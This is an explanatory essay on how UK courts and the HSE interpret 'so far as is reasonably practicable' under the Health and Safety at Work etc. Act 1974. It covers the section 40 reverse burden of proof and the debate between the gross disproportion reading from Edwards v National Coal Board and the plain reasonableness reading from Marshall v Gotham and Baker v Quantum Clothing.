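# The meaning of "reasonably practicable" in UK case law and the reverse burden of proof

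## The duty in the 1974 Act and the terms a court uses

The phrase "reasonably practicable" limits most safety duties in British law. The main statute, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 ("the 1974 Act"), obliges employers and others to keep people safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". Parliament did not define the phrase, so the courts have had to. Since the Court of Appeal decided *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949, they have read it as a weighing of the quantum of risk against the sacrifice. The quantum of risk is the size of the risk, which depends on both how likely the harm is and how grave it would be. The sacrifice is the money, time and trouble that a precaution would require of the duty-holder, the person or company on whom the statute places the duty. The duty-holder must take a possible precaution unless its sacrifice is out of proportion to the risk.

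Failure to meet the duty is a crime. In most criminal trials the prosecution must prove everything that guilt depends on, but under section 40 of the 1974 Act the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

### The duties and the offence

Section 2 of the 1974 Act requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of its employees, so far as is reasonably practicable. This includes safe machinery and ways of working, the handling and storage of substances, training and supervision, and the state of the workplace and the routes in and out of it. Section 3 requires the employer to run its "undertaking" (its business or other activity) so that it does not expose other people it may affect, such as customers, contractors, patients and passers-by, to risks to their health or safety, again so far as is reasonably practicable. Some self-employed people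 owe the same duty. Since the duty in section 3 concerns exposure to risk, it can be broken before anyone is hurt.

Under section 33, failing to discharge any of the duties in sections 2 to 7 is an offence. Schedule 3A sets the maximum penalty in the Crown Court at two years' imprisonment, an unlimited fine, or both.

Under section 37, a director, manager, secretary or similar officer is guilty along with the company, and can be imprisoned, if the offence happened with that person's consent or connivance, or was attributable to that person's neglect. Helen Turner, an inspector at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the main regulator and prosecutor under the 1974 Act, explained the terms in *Dealing with the controlling mind*: someone who consents knows what is going on and agrees to it, someone who connives knows what is going on, and someone who neglects has failed in an obligation regarding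 it. According to HSE's *Legal responsibilities of employers*, the courts have confirmed that directors cannot avoid a charge of neglect by arranging the business so that they remain ignorant.

*R v AH Ltd* (2021) shows how these sections work together. A resident of a nursing home died in 2015 of burns to her legs, after scalding water entered the bath in which two carers were washing her. The prosecution alleged that the bath's thermostatic mixer valve, which was meant to limit the temperature at the tap, was the wrong type, had never been serviced and was defective. It also alleged that the right valve, properly maintained, would have prevented the death. The resident was not an employee, so the charge against the company was under sections 3 and 33. The charge against one of its directors added section 37. The case reached the Court of Appeal before any trial because the parties wanted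 a ruling on who had to prove what under section 40.

### The wording of section 40

Section 40 applies to any prosecution for breach of a duty to do something "so far as is reasonably practicable" or "so far as is practicable", or to use "the best practicable means". Depending on the duty's wording, "it shall be for the accused to prove" that doing more was not reasonably practicable, that doing more was not practicable, or that no better practicable means existed.

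In February 1975 the MP Mr Skeet asked the government to amend section 40 to put the onus back on the prosecution. Harold Walker, answering for the Department of Employment, refused (Hansard, 1975). He said section 40 was there "to put beyond doubt the burden of proof" in these cases, and that defendants would already have had to consider, as part of their statutory duty, what means were practicable to protect others. On this view, an employer has to explain in court the thinking it should have done anyway.

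Section 40 does not apply to every offence under the Act. Section 7 requires an employee to take "reasonable care" at work, and because that duty contains none of the phrases in section 40, the prosecution has to prove that the employee was careless. An employer tried over the same accident may therefore bear a burden of proof that its employee does not.

### Three strengths of duty

If a firm runs a press with an exposed moving part, how much it must do to guard that part depends on a few words in the relevant regulation.

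If the regulation states only that the firm "shall" fit a guard, the duty is absolute. HSE's *Proving the offence*, part of its enforcement guide, states that a defendant cannot argue that the step was impracticable, difficult or even impossible. If nobody can make a guard that leaves the press usable, the firm has to stop using the press.

If the regulation requires a guard "so far as is practicable", impossibility becomes a defence, because the firm need only do what current knowledge and invention allow. Cost is still no defence, so if a suitable guard exists, the firm must fit it, even if it costs more than the press.

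A duty to act "so far as is reasonably practicable" takes cost into account, so the firm may leave the guard off if the sacrifice is out of proportion to the injuries the guard would prevent. HSE's guide follows *Edwards* and sets the threshold at "gross disproportion", a much more demanding test than an even balance of cost against benefit. This is still the weakest of the three duties, because it is the only one that lets a firm decline an effective precaution that it could have bought.

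The strength of a duty depends on whether a qualifying phrase follows the word "shall", since both strict and weaker duties use that word. Section 2 of the 1974 Act contains both kinds. The general duty to ensure employees' safety is qualified by the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". The duty to prepare a written safety policy and bring it to employees' notice has no such qualification, so an employer who owes that duty cannot argue in defence that writing the policy would have taken too much effort.

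### Burdens and standards of proof

An accident can lead to criminal and civil proceedings. In criminal proceedings, a public prosecutor accuses the duty-holder of an offence and seeks punishment. The prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, which means that the jury or magistrates should convict only if they are sure. In civil proceedings, the injured person (the claimant) sues for compensation and must prove the case on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard that requires showing only that it is more likely than not to be true.

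The standard of proof is how strong the proof must be, and the burden of proof is the duty to supply it. Lawyers distinguish two burdens. A party with the *legal burden* on a fact has to persuade the court of it, and loses on that point if the court is left undecided. A party with only an *evidential burden* has to produce enough evidence to put the matter in issue, after which the other side must disprove it. A man on trial for assault who claims self-defence, for example, has only an evidential burden. If he points to some evidence that the other man swung first, the prosecution must make the jury sure that he was not defending himself. The judge decides during the trial whether a party has met an evidential burden, and the jury or magistrates decide at the end whether a party has met a legal burden.

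Section 40 creates a reverse burden, which is a rule that makes the defendant prove a matter on which guilt depends. In *R v Davies* (2002) the Court of Appeal held that this is a legal burden and not merely an evidential one. As HSE notes, a defendant with a legal burden need only prove the point on the balance of probabilities, which is the civil standard.

The choice between the two burdens matters most when the evidence is close. In the nursing home case, the jury might be sure that the home exposed its residents to a risk of scalding, but find the evidence evenly balanced on whether better valves were reasonably practicable. If the company had only an evidential burden, the jury would have to acquit, because the prosecution would not have made it sure on that point. Under the interpretation of section 40 in *Davies*, the jury must convict.

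### Which decisions bind

In England and Wales, a prosecution under the 1974 Act begins in a magistrates' court, and the more serious cases go to a jury trial in the Crown Court. Appeals from the Crown Court can go to the Court of Appeal and, rarely, to the Supreme Court, which took over from the House of Lords in 2009. Civil claims start before a judge in the County Court or the High Court and can be appealed to the same two courts. Each court must follow the decisions of those above it, and the Court of Appeal must usually also follow its own earlier decisions.

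Later courts have to follow only the reasoning that the judges needed to decide the case. A remark they did not need is *obiter*, said in passing, and a later court may find it persuasive but does not have to follow it.

The line between the two can be unclear, as it was in *AH Ltd*. The company argued that *Davies* was wrong and that section 40 should impose only an evidential burden. The prosecution replied that the House of Lords had approved *Davies* in *R v Chargot* (2008). The Court of Appeal accepted that this approval "may have been obiter in the limited sense" that the House was deciding a slightly different question. But it held that the approval was clear and binding, and refused permission to appeal.

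The Supreme Court has more freedom, and even a narrow majority can displace a reading that employers and claimants have relied on for years. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group* (2011), a knitting worker's claim for hearing loss, it found for the employers by three to two. The barrister Robert O'Leary pointed out in *Loud & clear?* that the majority also overruled *Larner v British Steel*, a Court of Appeal decision on the Factories Act 1961 that lower courts had followed since 1993.

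### Why the leading cases are old injury claims

Like *Baker*, most of the leading decisions on what "reasonably practicable" means are compensation claims, not prosecutions under the 1974 Act. Injured workers or their families brought them under the older mining and factory Acts, which used the same words. For instance, section 29 of the Factories Act 1961, as quoted in the UK Supreme Court's press summary of *Baker*, required that every workplace should "so far as is reasonably practicable, be made and kept safe".

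This is partly because, under section 47, Part I of the 1974 Act gives no one a right to sue for breach of the general duties in sections 2 to 7. Disputes about those duties therefore reach the courts mainly as prosecutions, which are a poor source of law on what "reasonably practicable" means. Whether a precaution was reasonably practicable is a question of fact, and a jury gives its verdict without reasons. A judge who decides a compensation claim must explain in writing why the employer did or did not have to take the precaution.

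The old decisions still guide criminal courts because Parliament reused the same phrase in the 1974 Act. Parliament also stated in section 1 that the new system would progressively replace the older Acts and was "designed to maintain or improve the standards" under them, so the phrase is unlikely to demand less than it did before. Civil decisions are also used in criminal cases. HSE's guide to proving an offence cites *Edwards*, a civil claim, for the test of reasonable practicability, and the Court of Appeal considered *Baker* in a criminal appeal, *R v Tangerine Confectionery* (2011), within months of the Supreme Court's decision in *Baker*.

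Courts can use civil cases to interpret "reasonably practicable", but not to decide who must prove it in a criminal trial, because section 40 governs only prosecutions. In *AH Ltd*, counsel relied on *Baker* and *Tangerine* to challenge the reverse burden, but the judges said they could not see how *Tangerine* helped him.

There have since been fewer new civil decisions. Until 2013 a worker could generally sue for damage caused by breach of a health and safety *regulation* (a detailed rule that ministers make under the 1974 Act), even though the general duties gave no such right. Section 69 of the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 reversed that rule for breaches on or after 1 October 2013. A claimant can now sue on a safety regulation, or on one of the older statutes such as the Factories Act, only if regulations expressly allow it. According to the Explanatory Notes to the 2013 Act,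 the claimant normally has to prove instead that the employer was negligent.

The notes trace the change to Professor Löfstedt's 2011 review of safety law, in which he objected to regulations that made employers pay compensation even after they had done everything reasonable. His objection was to absolute duties, but section 69 also removes claims under regulations that require only what is reasonably practicable. It did not change the criminal offences. Whether the section applies depends on the date of the breach, so claims about earlier breaches survive, subject to the usual time limits, even if the illness appears later. The notes give the example of mesothelioma, a cancer that can appear decades after exposure to asbestos.

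### ALARP

Engineers and regulators seldom use the statutory phrase. They usually speak of reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The general duties in the 1974 Act do not contain that expression, but it describes the same obligation in terms of the risk that remains once the duty-holder has done as much as the statute requires. British regulators treat the two as one test, although some engineers, notably in Australia, deny that they are the same.

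The size of a risk does not by itself show whether the duty-holder has complied. A large risk can be ALARP if every further precaution would cost far too much for the risk it removed, while a small risk may fail the test because a cheap precaution is still available.

Judges and commentators disagree about how to weigh risk against sacrifice. Some hold that a duty-holder may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice it requires greatly exceeds the risk it would avert. Others ask only what was reasonable in the circumstances, with no fixed preference for safety. A separate dispute concerns who must prove the result of the weighing, and whether it is fair to convict a defendant who may have done enough. The first dispute affects the second because the more the weighing favours safety, the more a defendant has to prove under section 40.

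## Edwards v National Coal Board and the gross disproportion reading

The gross disproportion reading, which favours safety when risk is weighed against cost, comes from one sentence by Lord Justice Asquith in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). People now cite the case for its strictness, but at the time it was a compromise. The claimant had argued that a mine owner could not plead cost at all, and the Court of Appeal held that the owner could.

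### The death at Marine Colliery

Joseph Edwards was a timberman at Marine Colliery in South Wales. Less than a year after the National Coal Board took over the country's mines, he was walking along a travelling road, an underground passage that miners use to get to and from work, when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The side was hard fireclay, and nobody had propped or lined it at that point. It contained a "glassy slant", a slippery surface that does not bind to the material around it, in this case a fossilised tree. Inspection could not have revealed this one, though people had occasionally seen others in the same road.

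His widow brought the claim, as the casebook chapter *Reasonably practicable* records. She argued that the Board should have timbered the whole road, which was only about 400 yards long and already had supports along roughly half its length. The trial judge rejected her claim in negligence because the Board could not reasonably have foreseen or found the defect. She did not pursue negligence on appeal, which left only her claim under the Coal Mines Act 1911.

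Section 49 of that Act required without qualification that the roof and sides of every travelling road "shall be made secure". The qualification came from another section, but accounts of the case differ on which one. Some cite section 50. The law report, as summarised in CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board*, cites section 102(8), under which an owner escaped civil liability by proving that it was not reasonably practicable "to avoid or prevent the breach". Section 50 seems to have covered a different subject, since the mining rules in vLex's *General Regulations* refer to it for the duties of workmen who put up roof and side supports.

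The drafting helped the widow because she had to prove only that the side was not secure, which the fall had made plain. The Board had to prove its defence, including any argument about cost. Section 40 of the 1974 Act places a similar burden on defendants.

### Every road, or this one

The Board argued that nothing had marked out this stretch of road as dangerous. It said that if it had to support this side, it would have to support every road in every mine in case one hid a defect, which would be "an altogether impossible burden". The trial judge agreed.

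The widow's counsel replied that the defence did not cover an owner who had left the walls unsupported to save money. Counsel argued that it applied only where an unforeseen accident, or interference by an unauthorised person, had made the breach impossible to prevent, and that evidence of cost was inadmissible. Counsel's fallback argument was stronger: if the court counted the cost of timbering all the roads, it also had to count all the miners whom the timber would protect.

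The Court of Appeal unanimously found for the widow, but the judges took different approaches. Lord Justice Singleton considered only the road where Edwards died and saw no reason why the Board could not have secured the rest of it as it had secured the first half. Lord Justice Tucker looked "primarily at the particular part of the particular mine", but would also have considered everything else the owner had to do. Lord Justice Asquith did not need to choose between these approaches, because he thought the Board had failed to prove its case on either. The usual summary, that the question was which roads needed shoring up and not whether to shore up every road, omits these differences.

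The Board had offered no adequate evidence of the risk or the cost, either for this road or for the mines as a whole. According to CASCAIDr, the Board's officials "had never applied their minds" to whether they could reasonably support this road, although more than half of the existing roads already had artificial support.

Tucker described evidence that might have given the Board a defence. The Board had inherited some roads with timber and some without, and it could have shown that it had a plan for securing them all, that certain areas came first, and that it could not reasonably have reached this pit by the time of the accident. So an owner with a huge backlog of work has a defence under *Edwards* if it has thought about the order in which to do the work.

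### Asquith's sentence

Asquith built on *Coltness Iron Co v Sharp*, which the House of Lords had decided under the same Act a decade earlier. An engineer had taken the guard off a machine to repair and test it, and another worker put his hand into the moving parts. Most of the judges held that nobody could have kept the machine fenced during the repair. Only Lord Atkin weighed the risk against the burden of preventing it. The machine had been exposed for a few minutes in a place where other workers were unlikely to go, and he thought the "time, trouble and expense" of any other protection "so disproportionate" that the owner had proved its defence. The trial judge had reached the opposite conclusion on the same facts, reasoning that a couple of trestles or planks would have kept people out.

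In *Edwards*, Asquith endorsed Atkin's approach and turned it into a procedure. He said "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible", so an owner need not take every possible precaution. The owner must make a "computation", weighing the quantum of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". If the owner shows "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk "insignificant in relation to the sacrifice", it has discharged the onus.

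The owner must do this weighing, and must do it at a time "anterior to the accident". A court therefore cannot hold the owner to what only the accident revealed, such as the position of a fossilised tree. The owner also cannot argue afterwards that only one man died, if the danger beforehand extended to everyone who used the road.

The word "gross" weights the test in favour of safety. Suppose that timbering a road would cost £30,000 and would prevent deaths and injuries valued at £20,000. If cost and benefit were weighed equally, the owner could leave the timber out. On Asquith's test, read as a threshold, the owner probably has to put it in, because a cost 50% more than the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate. If the timber cost £2 million, the owner could refuse. Asquith did not say at what point between those two costs the disproportion becomes gross.

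Asquith's sentence is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The Board bore the onus and brought no evidence, so it would have lost on any threshold. The court therefore never had to apply a gross disproportion test, and the word "gross" was arguably obiter. Neither of the other judges adopted it in his own reasoning. Asquith also said that the owner succeeds *if* the disproportion is gross, not *only if* it is, which leaves open whether a smaller disproportion would be enough.

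Still, the rest of the case supports some weighting in favour of precautions. Lord Atkin had spoken of a cost "so disproportionate", which means more than slightly above the benefit. Tucker thought that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry. Singleton was inclined to go further than Asquith. He first thought the defence covered only an owner who had done "everything reasonably possible", but he accepted a comparison of costs because of what Atkin had said. None of the three judges suggested that an owner could refuse a precaution merely because it cost a little more than it was worth.

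### Why tilt the scales at all

Part of the argument rests on the purpose of safety statutes. An injured worker could already sue for negligence, and a court can weigh the risk against the trouble of avoiding it when deciding such a claim. A statute that required exactly the same weighing would change little except who has to prove the result. Lord Upjohn, in a 1960s House of Lords case that the UK Supreme Court quoted in *Baker*, said that the whole object of the Factories Act was "to reinforce the common law obligation of the employer", and tilting the weighing towards safety is one way to do that.

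Gilles (2002), in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, found that when English judges balance costs and benefits in ordinary negligence cases, they often require a precaution unless its cost is disproportionately, not just marginally, greater than its benefit. If so, disproportion does not distinguish the statutory duty from negligence, which weakens the preceding argument. The finding also makes the *Edwards* test look less unusual, since judges often take a similar approach where no statute requires it.

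A further reason is that the size of the risk is uncertain. In its published principles for inspectors, HSE argues that giving extra weight to the benefits of a precaution partly makes up for imprecision in the comparison. It says this matters more as the risk rises, because a mistake then means more unexpected deaths and injuries, and that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely but very destructive events. In the timbering example, if the £20,000 were really £60,000, an owner working to an even balance would have left out a precaution worth twice its cost.

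An economist could object that the true figure might just as easily be £5,000, and that the estimate already includes a value for the deaths. Uncertainty alone does not justify weighting the test towards safety if errors are equally likely in either direction. But under *Edwards* the owner makes the estimate and saves money if it is low. A demanding threshold reduces what the owner can gain by skewing the figures.

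Probably the best reason is that one party pays for the precaution and another gets hurt without it. Someone who decides against a smoke alarm for a house he lives in alone saves the money and takes the risk himself, but when a mine owner decides against timber, the owner saves the money and the miner takes the risk. Singleton remarked in *Edwards* that some owners who considered their roof and sides safe seemed to have made a practice of taking "the risk of a civil action".

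Later in 1949 Lord Justice Jenkins made the point more sharply in *Stone v Bolton*, a negligence claim by a woman hit by a cricket ball outside her house. He said the club might well decide that running the risk was better than paying for a wire screen or giving up the ground, but he could not see on what principle it could "require people in Beckenham Road to accept the risk". The House of Lords reversed the decision. Most of the judges held that an injury was too unlikely for the club to have a duty to guard against it. This settled the claim without answering Jenkins's question, which is harder to avoid when the danger is substantial.

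The threshold also determines who bears the loss when a precaution costs somewhat more than it is worth. If cost and risk were weighed equally, the owner could leave the precaution out and, if someone died, would owe the family nothing under the statute. Under the *Edwards* test, the owner must either take the precaution or compensate the family. This is easy to defend as a rule for compensation, but harder to defend in a prosecution, where the owner is convicted and any fine does not go to the person who was hurt.

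### Smith's version in 2009

Lady Justice Smith restated the test in the Court of Appeal in *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, the knitting worker's claim. Her judgment gives the fullest modern argument for weighting the test in favour of safety, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision, and Lord Mance called her requirement of disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the Act.

She held that "there must be at least a substantial disproportion" before an employer could leave a precaution out. "Substantial" may not mean the same as "gross": on the words alone, a cost of twice the benefit could be a substantial disproportion without being a gross one. *Baker v. Quantum* (2009), a note from Old Square Chambers, whose barrister John Hendy QC led the claimant's team, treats the two as equivalent, so that the disproportion has to be substantial enough to be gross.

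Smith also dealt with the employer that never made Asquith's computation. That failure does not by itself make the employer liable. But if the employer should have known of the risk, it must prove in court that making the workplace safe would not have been reasonably practicable even if it had known of the risk and made the computation.

Smith read "quantum of risk" as covering the gravity of the harm as well as its likelihood, and thought Asquith must have meant this. Her reading is sensible, but it is doubtful that Asquith meant it. A few months after *Edwards*, he sat in *Paris v Stepney Borough Council*, in which a garage mechanic with one good eye had lost it to a chip of metal because his employer had not given him goggles. Asquith held that only a greater chance of injury was relevant to liability, and not "a risk of greater injury". The House of Lords unanimously rejected that view,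 though it split three to two on whether the employer was liable. Smith's definition is good law because of *Paris*, even if Asquith meant something else in 1949.

Her test made little difference on the facts. Ear protection was neither difficult nor expensive to provide, and she thought that expert advice would have told the employers to expect significant hearing loss in a substantial minority of the workers. On those premises, the employers would have struggled even under an even balance. The main dispute in *Baker* was over what they should have known and when. So in both of the decisions that most clearly support a tilt, the claimant could probably have won without one.

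### HSE's adoption of the test

Much of the reading's practical influence comes from HSE, which treats *Edwards* as the key case. It tells its inspectors that a duty-holder can rule out a measure only if the sacrifice would be "grossly disproportionate to the benefits of the risk reduction". This changes Asquith's "if" to "only if", making gross disproportion a requirement where his sentence left that open. HSE describes the result as "a bias on the side of safety".

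HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, updated in April 2023, says that the process is "not one of balancing the costs and benefits of measures". Inspectors should start by presuming that the duty-holder will adopt the measure, and the duty-holder has to displace that presumption. The guide gives the example that spending £1 million would obviously be grossly disproportionate to save five staff from bruised knees, but obviously not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

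HSE's principles also fill in matters that the judges in *Edwards* left open:

- **What counts as sacrifice.** The cost of installing, running and maintaining the measure counts, and so does any production lost as a direct result. The duty-holder must subtract whatever it gains from the measure.
- **Ability to pay.** Whether the particular firm can afford the measure is irrelevant, so a struggling company owes the same precautions as a rich one.
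- **Where to apply a measure.** If a precaution would cost too much across a whole system, the duty-holder must still consider it for the places where the risk is particularly high or the cost low. This is the modern answer to the Coal Board's argument about every road in every mine.
- **Choosing between options.** Where several measures pass the test, the duty-holder must take the one that leaves the least risk. HSE will not accept "a less protected but significantly cheaper option".

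HSE believes that the permissible ratio of cost to benefit should rise with the risk, but says there is no authoritative case law on the question. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, HSE also acknowledges that the courts have not said what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, though parts of HSE use numerical rules of thumb. In most cases, inspectors avoid the problem by comparing what a firm does with established good practice.

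HSE accepts that none of this guidance binds a court. *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in the safety trade magazine SHP, points out that HSE's main authority was a personal injury claim decided before the 1974 Act. That objection is weak on its own, since criminal courts also rely on the older civil cases. Lord Mance's criticism in *Baker* is more serious, yet more than a decade later HSE still requires gross disproportion in its online guidance.

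The government may change the test for the nuclear industry. In November 2025 a taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended new regulations under the 1974 Act that would ask what is "proportionate" and drop the word "grossly". The law firm Burges Salmon, in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, described this as an attempt to give effect to Lord Mance's remark. In March 2026 ministers told Parliament that they accepted the taskforce's finding that nuclear regulation was "overly cautious".

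## Marshall v Gotham and the plain reasonableness reading

Lord Mance bases his objection to the disproportion requirement on the words of the statute. Parliament wrote "reasonably practicable", and a duty-holder who has taken every reasonable precaution seems to have done what those words require. They don't give safety a fixed advantage over cost. A court that insists on a *gross* disproportion adds a word that Parliament left out, and in a prosecution that word can decide whether a firm is guilty.

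Parliament could also have written the stricter "practicable" or imposed an absolute duty. The gross disproportion test is stricter than the ordinary sense of "reasonably practicable" but less strict than "practicable", and the 1974 Act has no phrase for a duty of that strength.

The best authority for this reading is *Marshall v Gotham Co Ltd* (1954). The accident was much like the one in *Edwards*, which the Court of Appeal had decided five years earlier, but the House of Lords found for the mine owner.

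### The gypsum mine

ICLR's *Marshall v. Gotham Co. Ld* (1952) reports that a workman died when marl, a soft clayey rock, fell from the roof of a gypsum mine. The cause was slickenside, a smooth surface inside the rock from which a piece can slip away. Nobody knew how to detect it before a fall. According to ICLR's *Marshall Appellant; and Gotham Co. Ld. Respondents* (1954), the company relied on tapping, in which miners strike the roof to find loose rock, and did not use props.

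Regulations made in 1938 required the mine's owner to make the roof secure so far as was reasonably practicable. The claimant argued that "reasonably practicable" meant no more than "practicable". On that reading, the owner had to prop every roof in the mine because it was possible to do so, even though nobody could have known which roof was dangerous.

In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Jenkins described the consequences of requiring every possible precaution. An owner would have to prop a roof even if the best mining engineers in the country said it was perfectly secure without support, which would be a pure waste of money. If an exceptional fall then broke the props, the owner would still be liable, because stronger props had been possible. Jenkins held that "reasonably practicable" covers "no more nor less than what is capable of being done" within the limits of what is reasonable,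 on the best assessment anyone could make just before the accident.

The House of Lords also rejected the claimant's argument. Lord Tucker, who had sat in *Edwards*, did not think the company could avoid liability by arguing that the roof had been "secure" in some everyday sense. He said that "secure" did not mean safe from earthquakes or an atom bomb, but did mean safe from every known geological hazard of mining. The company therefore needed the defence that propping was not reasonably practicable, and the judges' reasoning on that defence was part of why the company won.

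### Lord Reid's rule

Lord Reid said that a practicable precaution "must be taken unless in the whole circumstances that would be unreasonable". The owner therefore has to justify leaving a precaution out, but needs only a good reason and does not have to show that the cost exceeds the risk by any particular margin.

Lord Reid found good reason for not propping in four features of the case, which Lord Mance later listed in the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Baker*. The danger was very rare. Propping would have involved considerable, though not prohibitive, trouble and expense. The props would not have given anything like complete protection, and they would have given the miners a false sense of security. Lord Tucker relied on the same features and Lord Cohen agreed with him, so three of the five judges supported this reasoning.

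Rarity and expense fit easily into Asquith's computation of risk against sacrifice. Incomplete protection and false security are harder to fit in, because they concern the quality of the precaution. Suppose hidden slickenside would cause £40,000 of harm over the life of a mine, and props would cost £100,000. A cost two and a half times the risk may not be grossly disproportionate. But if the props would prevent only a quarter of the falls, they would cost ten times the £10,000 of harm they averted. And if miners who trusted the props tapped the roof less carefully, ordinary loose rock would kill some of them, and the props might do no good overall.

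Asquith's wording of the *Edwards* test compares the cost of a precaution with the whole risk, as if the precaution would remove all of it. Someone applying the test can allow for partial protection, as HSE does, by comparing the cost with the harm that the precaution would actually prevent.

*Marshall* rules out a test that excuses an owner only if the cost is ruinous, since the owner won although the expense was not prohibitive. It does not show that the owner would have lost under a gross disproportion test, because a considerable expense for partial protection against a very rare danger might well be grossly disproportionate. The judges did not have to decide the point, and neither did the judges in *Edwards*.

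### "Disproportionate" without "grossly"

Lord Oaksey agreed with Jenkins and said that what is reasonably practicable depends on whether the time, trouble and expense of the precautions are "disproportionate to the risk involved". His wording is close to Lord Atkin's in *Coltness Iron Co v Sharp*. Elliott and Appleby, a barrister and a solicitor who criticised the word "grossly" in the trade magazine *SHP*, mistakenly attribute Lord Oaksey's sentence to *Coltness*. The House of Lords decided *Coltness* in 1938, but Lord Oaksey did not receive his title until 1947, and ICLR lists him among the five judges in *Marshall*.

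The correction helps their argument because Lord Oaksey said "disproportionate", without "gross", five years after *Edwards* and in a higher court. If a judge had said it in 1938, one could treat Asquith's "gross" as a later refinement.

*Coltness* is less useful to either side, because a court hardly needs to weigh anything when a precaution would make the job impossible. According to the digest *Coltness Iron Co v Sharp*, Lord Macmillan's main point was that the engineer could not have watched the gearing on its test run with the guard in place. He added that keeping everyone away from a machine would certainly prevent injuries, but that employees must have access to mend it.

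Lord Oaksey's version still does not balance cost and risk evenly, because few people would call a cost of £21,000 disproportionate to a risk of £20,000. In the earlier timbering example, where the cost was 50% more than the benefit, either side could make a respectable argument.

Lord Keith said there was "no general rule or test that can safely be relied on". He could not accept, "as at present advised", that liability depended solely on the proportion between the risk and the sacrifice. None of the other judges went so far, and the words "as at present advised" mean that his view was provisional.

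His approach gives the plain reading its best answer to the argument that safety deserves extra weight because the employer saves the money while the worker runs the risk. A court that looks at all the circumstances can take that into account. It can ask more of an employer who exposes others to danger for profit than of a rescuer who has no time to do better, without fixing a margin that applies to both. But this makes it harder for a firm deciding whether to buy a precaution to predict what a court will say, and a firm that guesses wrong commits a crime. Requiring "gross" disproportion only partly solves this problem, because no court has said when disproportion becomes gross.

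### Lord Mance in Baker

In *Baker*, the Court of Appeal had seen what Old Square Chambers called a "marked difference" between what is reasonably practicable under a statute and what is reasonable in negligence. Lord Mance thought, at paragraph 82, that the criteria for the two "must on any view very largely" match. Both involve the nature, gravity and imminence of the risk, and the nature and proportionality of the steps that might address it. He therefore still treated proportionality as a factor to weigh, and objected only to making a set degree of disproportion a condition of the defence.

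Earlier judges had said similar things. In *Morris v West Hartlepool Steam Navigation* (1956), a negligence case about an unfenced hatch on a ship, Lord Reid said an employer must weigh the risk against the difficulty and expense of the precaution, much as he had done in *Marshall*. A year later Jenkins suggested that a statutory duty to provide safe access was stricter than ordinary care, but concluded that treating the two as roughly equal was, if not absolutely right, "not very far wrong".

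Lord Dyson answered the objection that the statute is unnecessary if the two tests are so close. He said that Parliament may want to set out existing duties in one clear document. Even if the standard of care is the same, he added, the statute differs in that the employer has to prove the defence and a breach is a crime. Lord Mance added that the employer cannot escape liability by handing the duty to a contractor. Lord Dyson admitted that the burden of proof is likely to decide few cases. In a prosecution, however, the objection has little force, because without the statute there would usually be no offence to try.

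Tying the statute to negligence may not remove the tilt altogether, because Gilles found a similar tilt in negligence cases. A court that followed Lord Mance could therefore end up close to Lord Oaksey's test.

Lord Mance used *Marshall* in paragraph 83 to show that "reasonably practicable" can have a broad meaning. In paragraph 84 he criticised Lady Justice Smith's requirement of "at least a substantial disproportion". He said she had drawn it from "dicta in two cases prior to *Marshall v Gotham*", and called it "an unjustified gloss" on words that require an employer "simply to show that he did all that was reasonably practicable". He did not mention "gross" disproportion there, but his objection must also apply to it, because "gross" is at least as demanding as "substantial".

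He worried that, in practice, Smith's approach would oblige an employer to act on any risk that was more than trivial, unless the trouble and cost were "prohibitive". This overstates her test, because she would have let a firm refuse a precaution that cost ten times what it was worth, even if the firm could easily afford it.

### Which of these statements bind

Paragraph 84 of Lord Mance's judgment is obiter, because he had already held that the workplaces were safe by the standards of the time and the employers therefore needed no defence. He said in paragraph 82 that the correctness of Smith's view "does not strictly arise". He was referring to her refusal to treat a risk as acceptable on the basis that an official code did, but the same is true of her disproportion requirement.

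Nor did a majority of the five justices clearly agree with it.

| Justice | Found for | On disproportion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lord Mance | Employers | Called the requirement of a substantial disproportion an unjustified gloss |
| Lord Dyson | Employers | Adopted Lord Mance's paragraphs 82 and 83, and did not mention 84 |
| Lord Saville | Employers | Agreed with the reasons of Lords Mance and Dyson, and said nothing specific |
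| Lord Kerr | Claimant | Held that the employer must establish a gross disproportion |
| Lord Clarke | Claimant | Cited Lord Kerr's paragraphs on the defence, without using the phrase himself |

Lord Dyson may have left out paragraph 84 on purpose. He accepted Smith's description of *Edwards* as the classic account of the phrase, and quoted Tucker's remark there that cost should weigh less as the risk grows. Lord Saville's view is less clear because he agreed with two judgments that differ on this point, but he agreed with them as reasons for allowing the appeal, and paragraph 84 was not one of those reasons. The safest count is one justice against the requirement and one for it, with Lord Clarke leaning towards Lord Kerr's view.

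Lord Kerr's statement is no more binding, because he dissented. He also said he was agreeing with Smith, although the phrase Lord Mance quoted from her was "substantial disproportion". The threshold made no difference to Lord Kerr's conclusion, because the trial judge had found that cost would never have been a valid reason for refusing hearing protection. On that finding, an employer who knew of the risk would have failed even a plain test of reasonableness.

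*Marshall* therefore remains the strongest authority on how to weigh risk against precautions. Its holding that "reasonably practicable" demands less than "practicable" binds every court below the Supreme Court, and a majority of the judges decided the case by looking at all the circumstances rather than a ratio alone. None of them used the phrase "gross disproportion", as Elliott and Appleby point out, though two referred to Asquith's judgment. Lord Mance, in his account of their speeches, mentions no disapproval of that judgment.

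The two cases are consistent if Asquith meant that gross disproportion was sufficient, but not necessary, for an owner to succeed. Gross disproportion would also be sufficient under Lord Reid's rule, since paying a vast sum to avert a tiny risk is unreasonable. HSE's "only if" version is much harder to reconcile with *Marshall*.

### Elliott and Appleby on crime and compensation

Elliott and Appleby argue that "grossly" has no support in law or logic. Part of their legal argument is that the judges in *Edwards* set a high standard because they were implying an exception into an Act that had none, and were reluctant to depart far from Parliament's wording. If CASCAIDr is right that the words "reasonably practicable" came from section 102(8) of the same Act, the judges had nothing to imply and this explanation fails.

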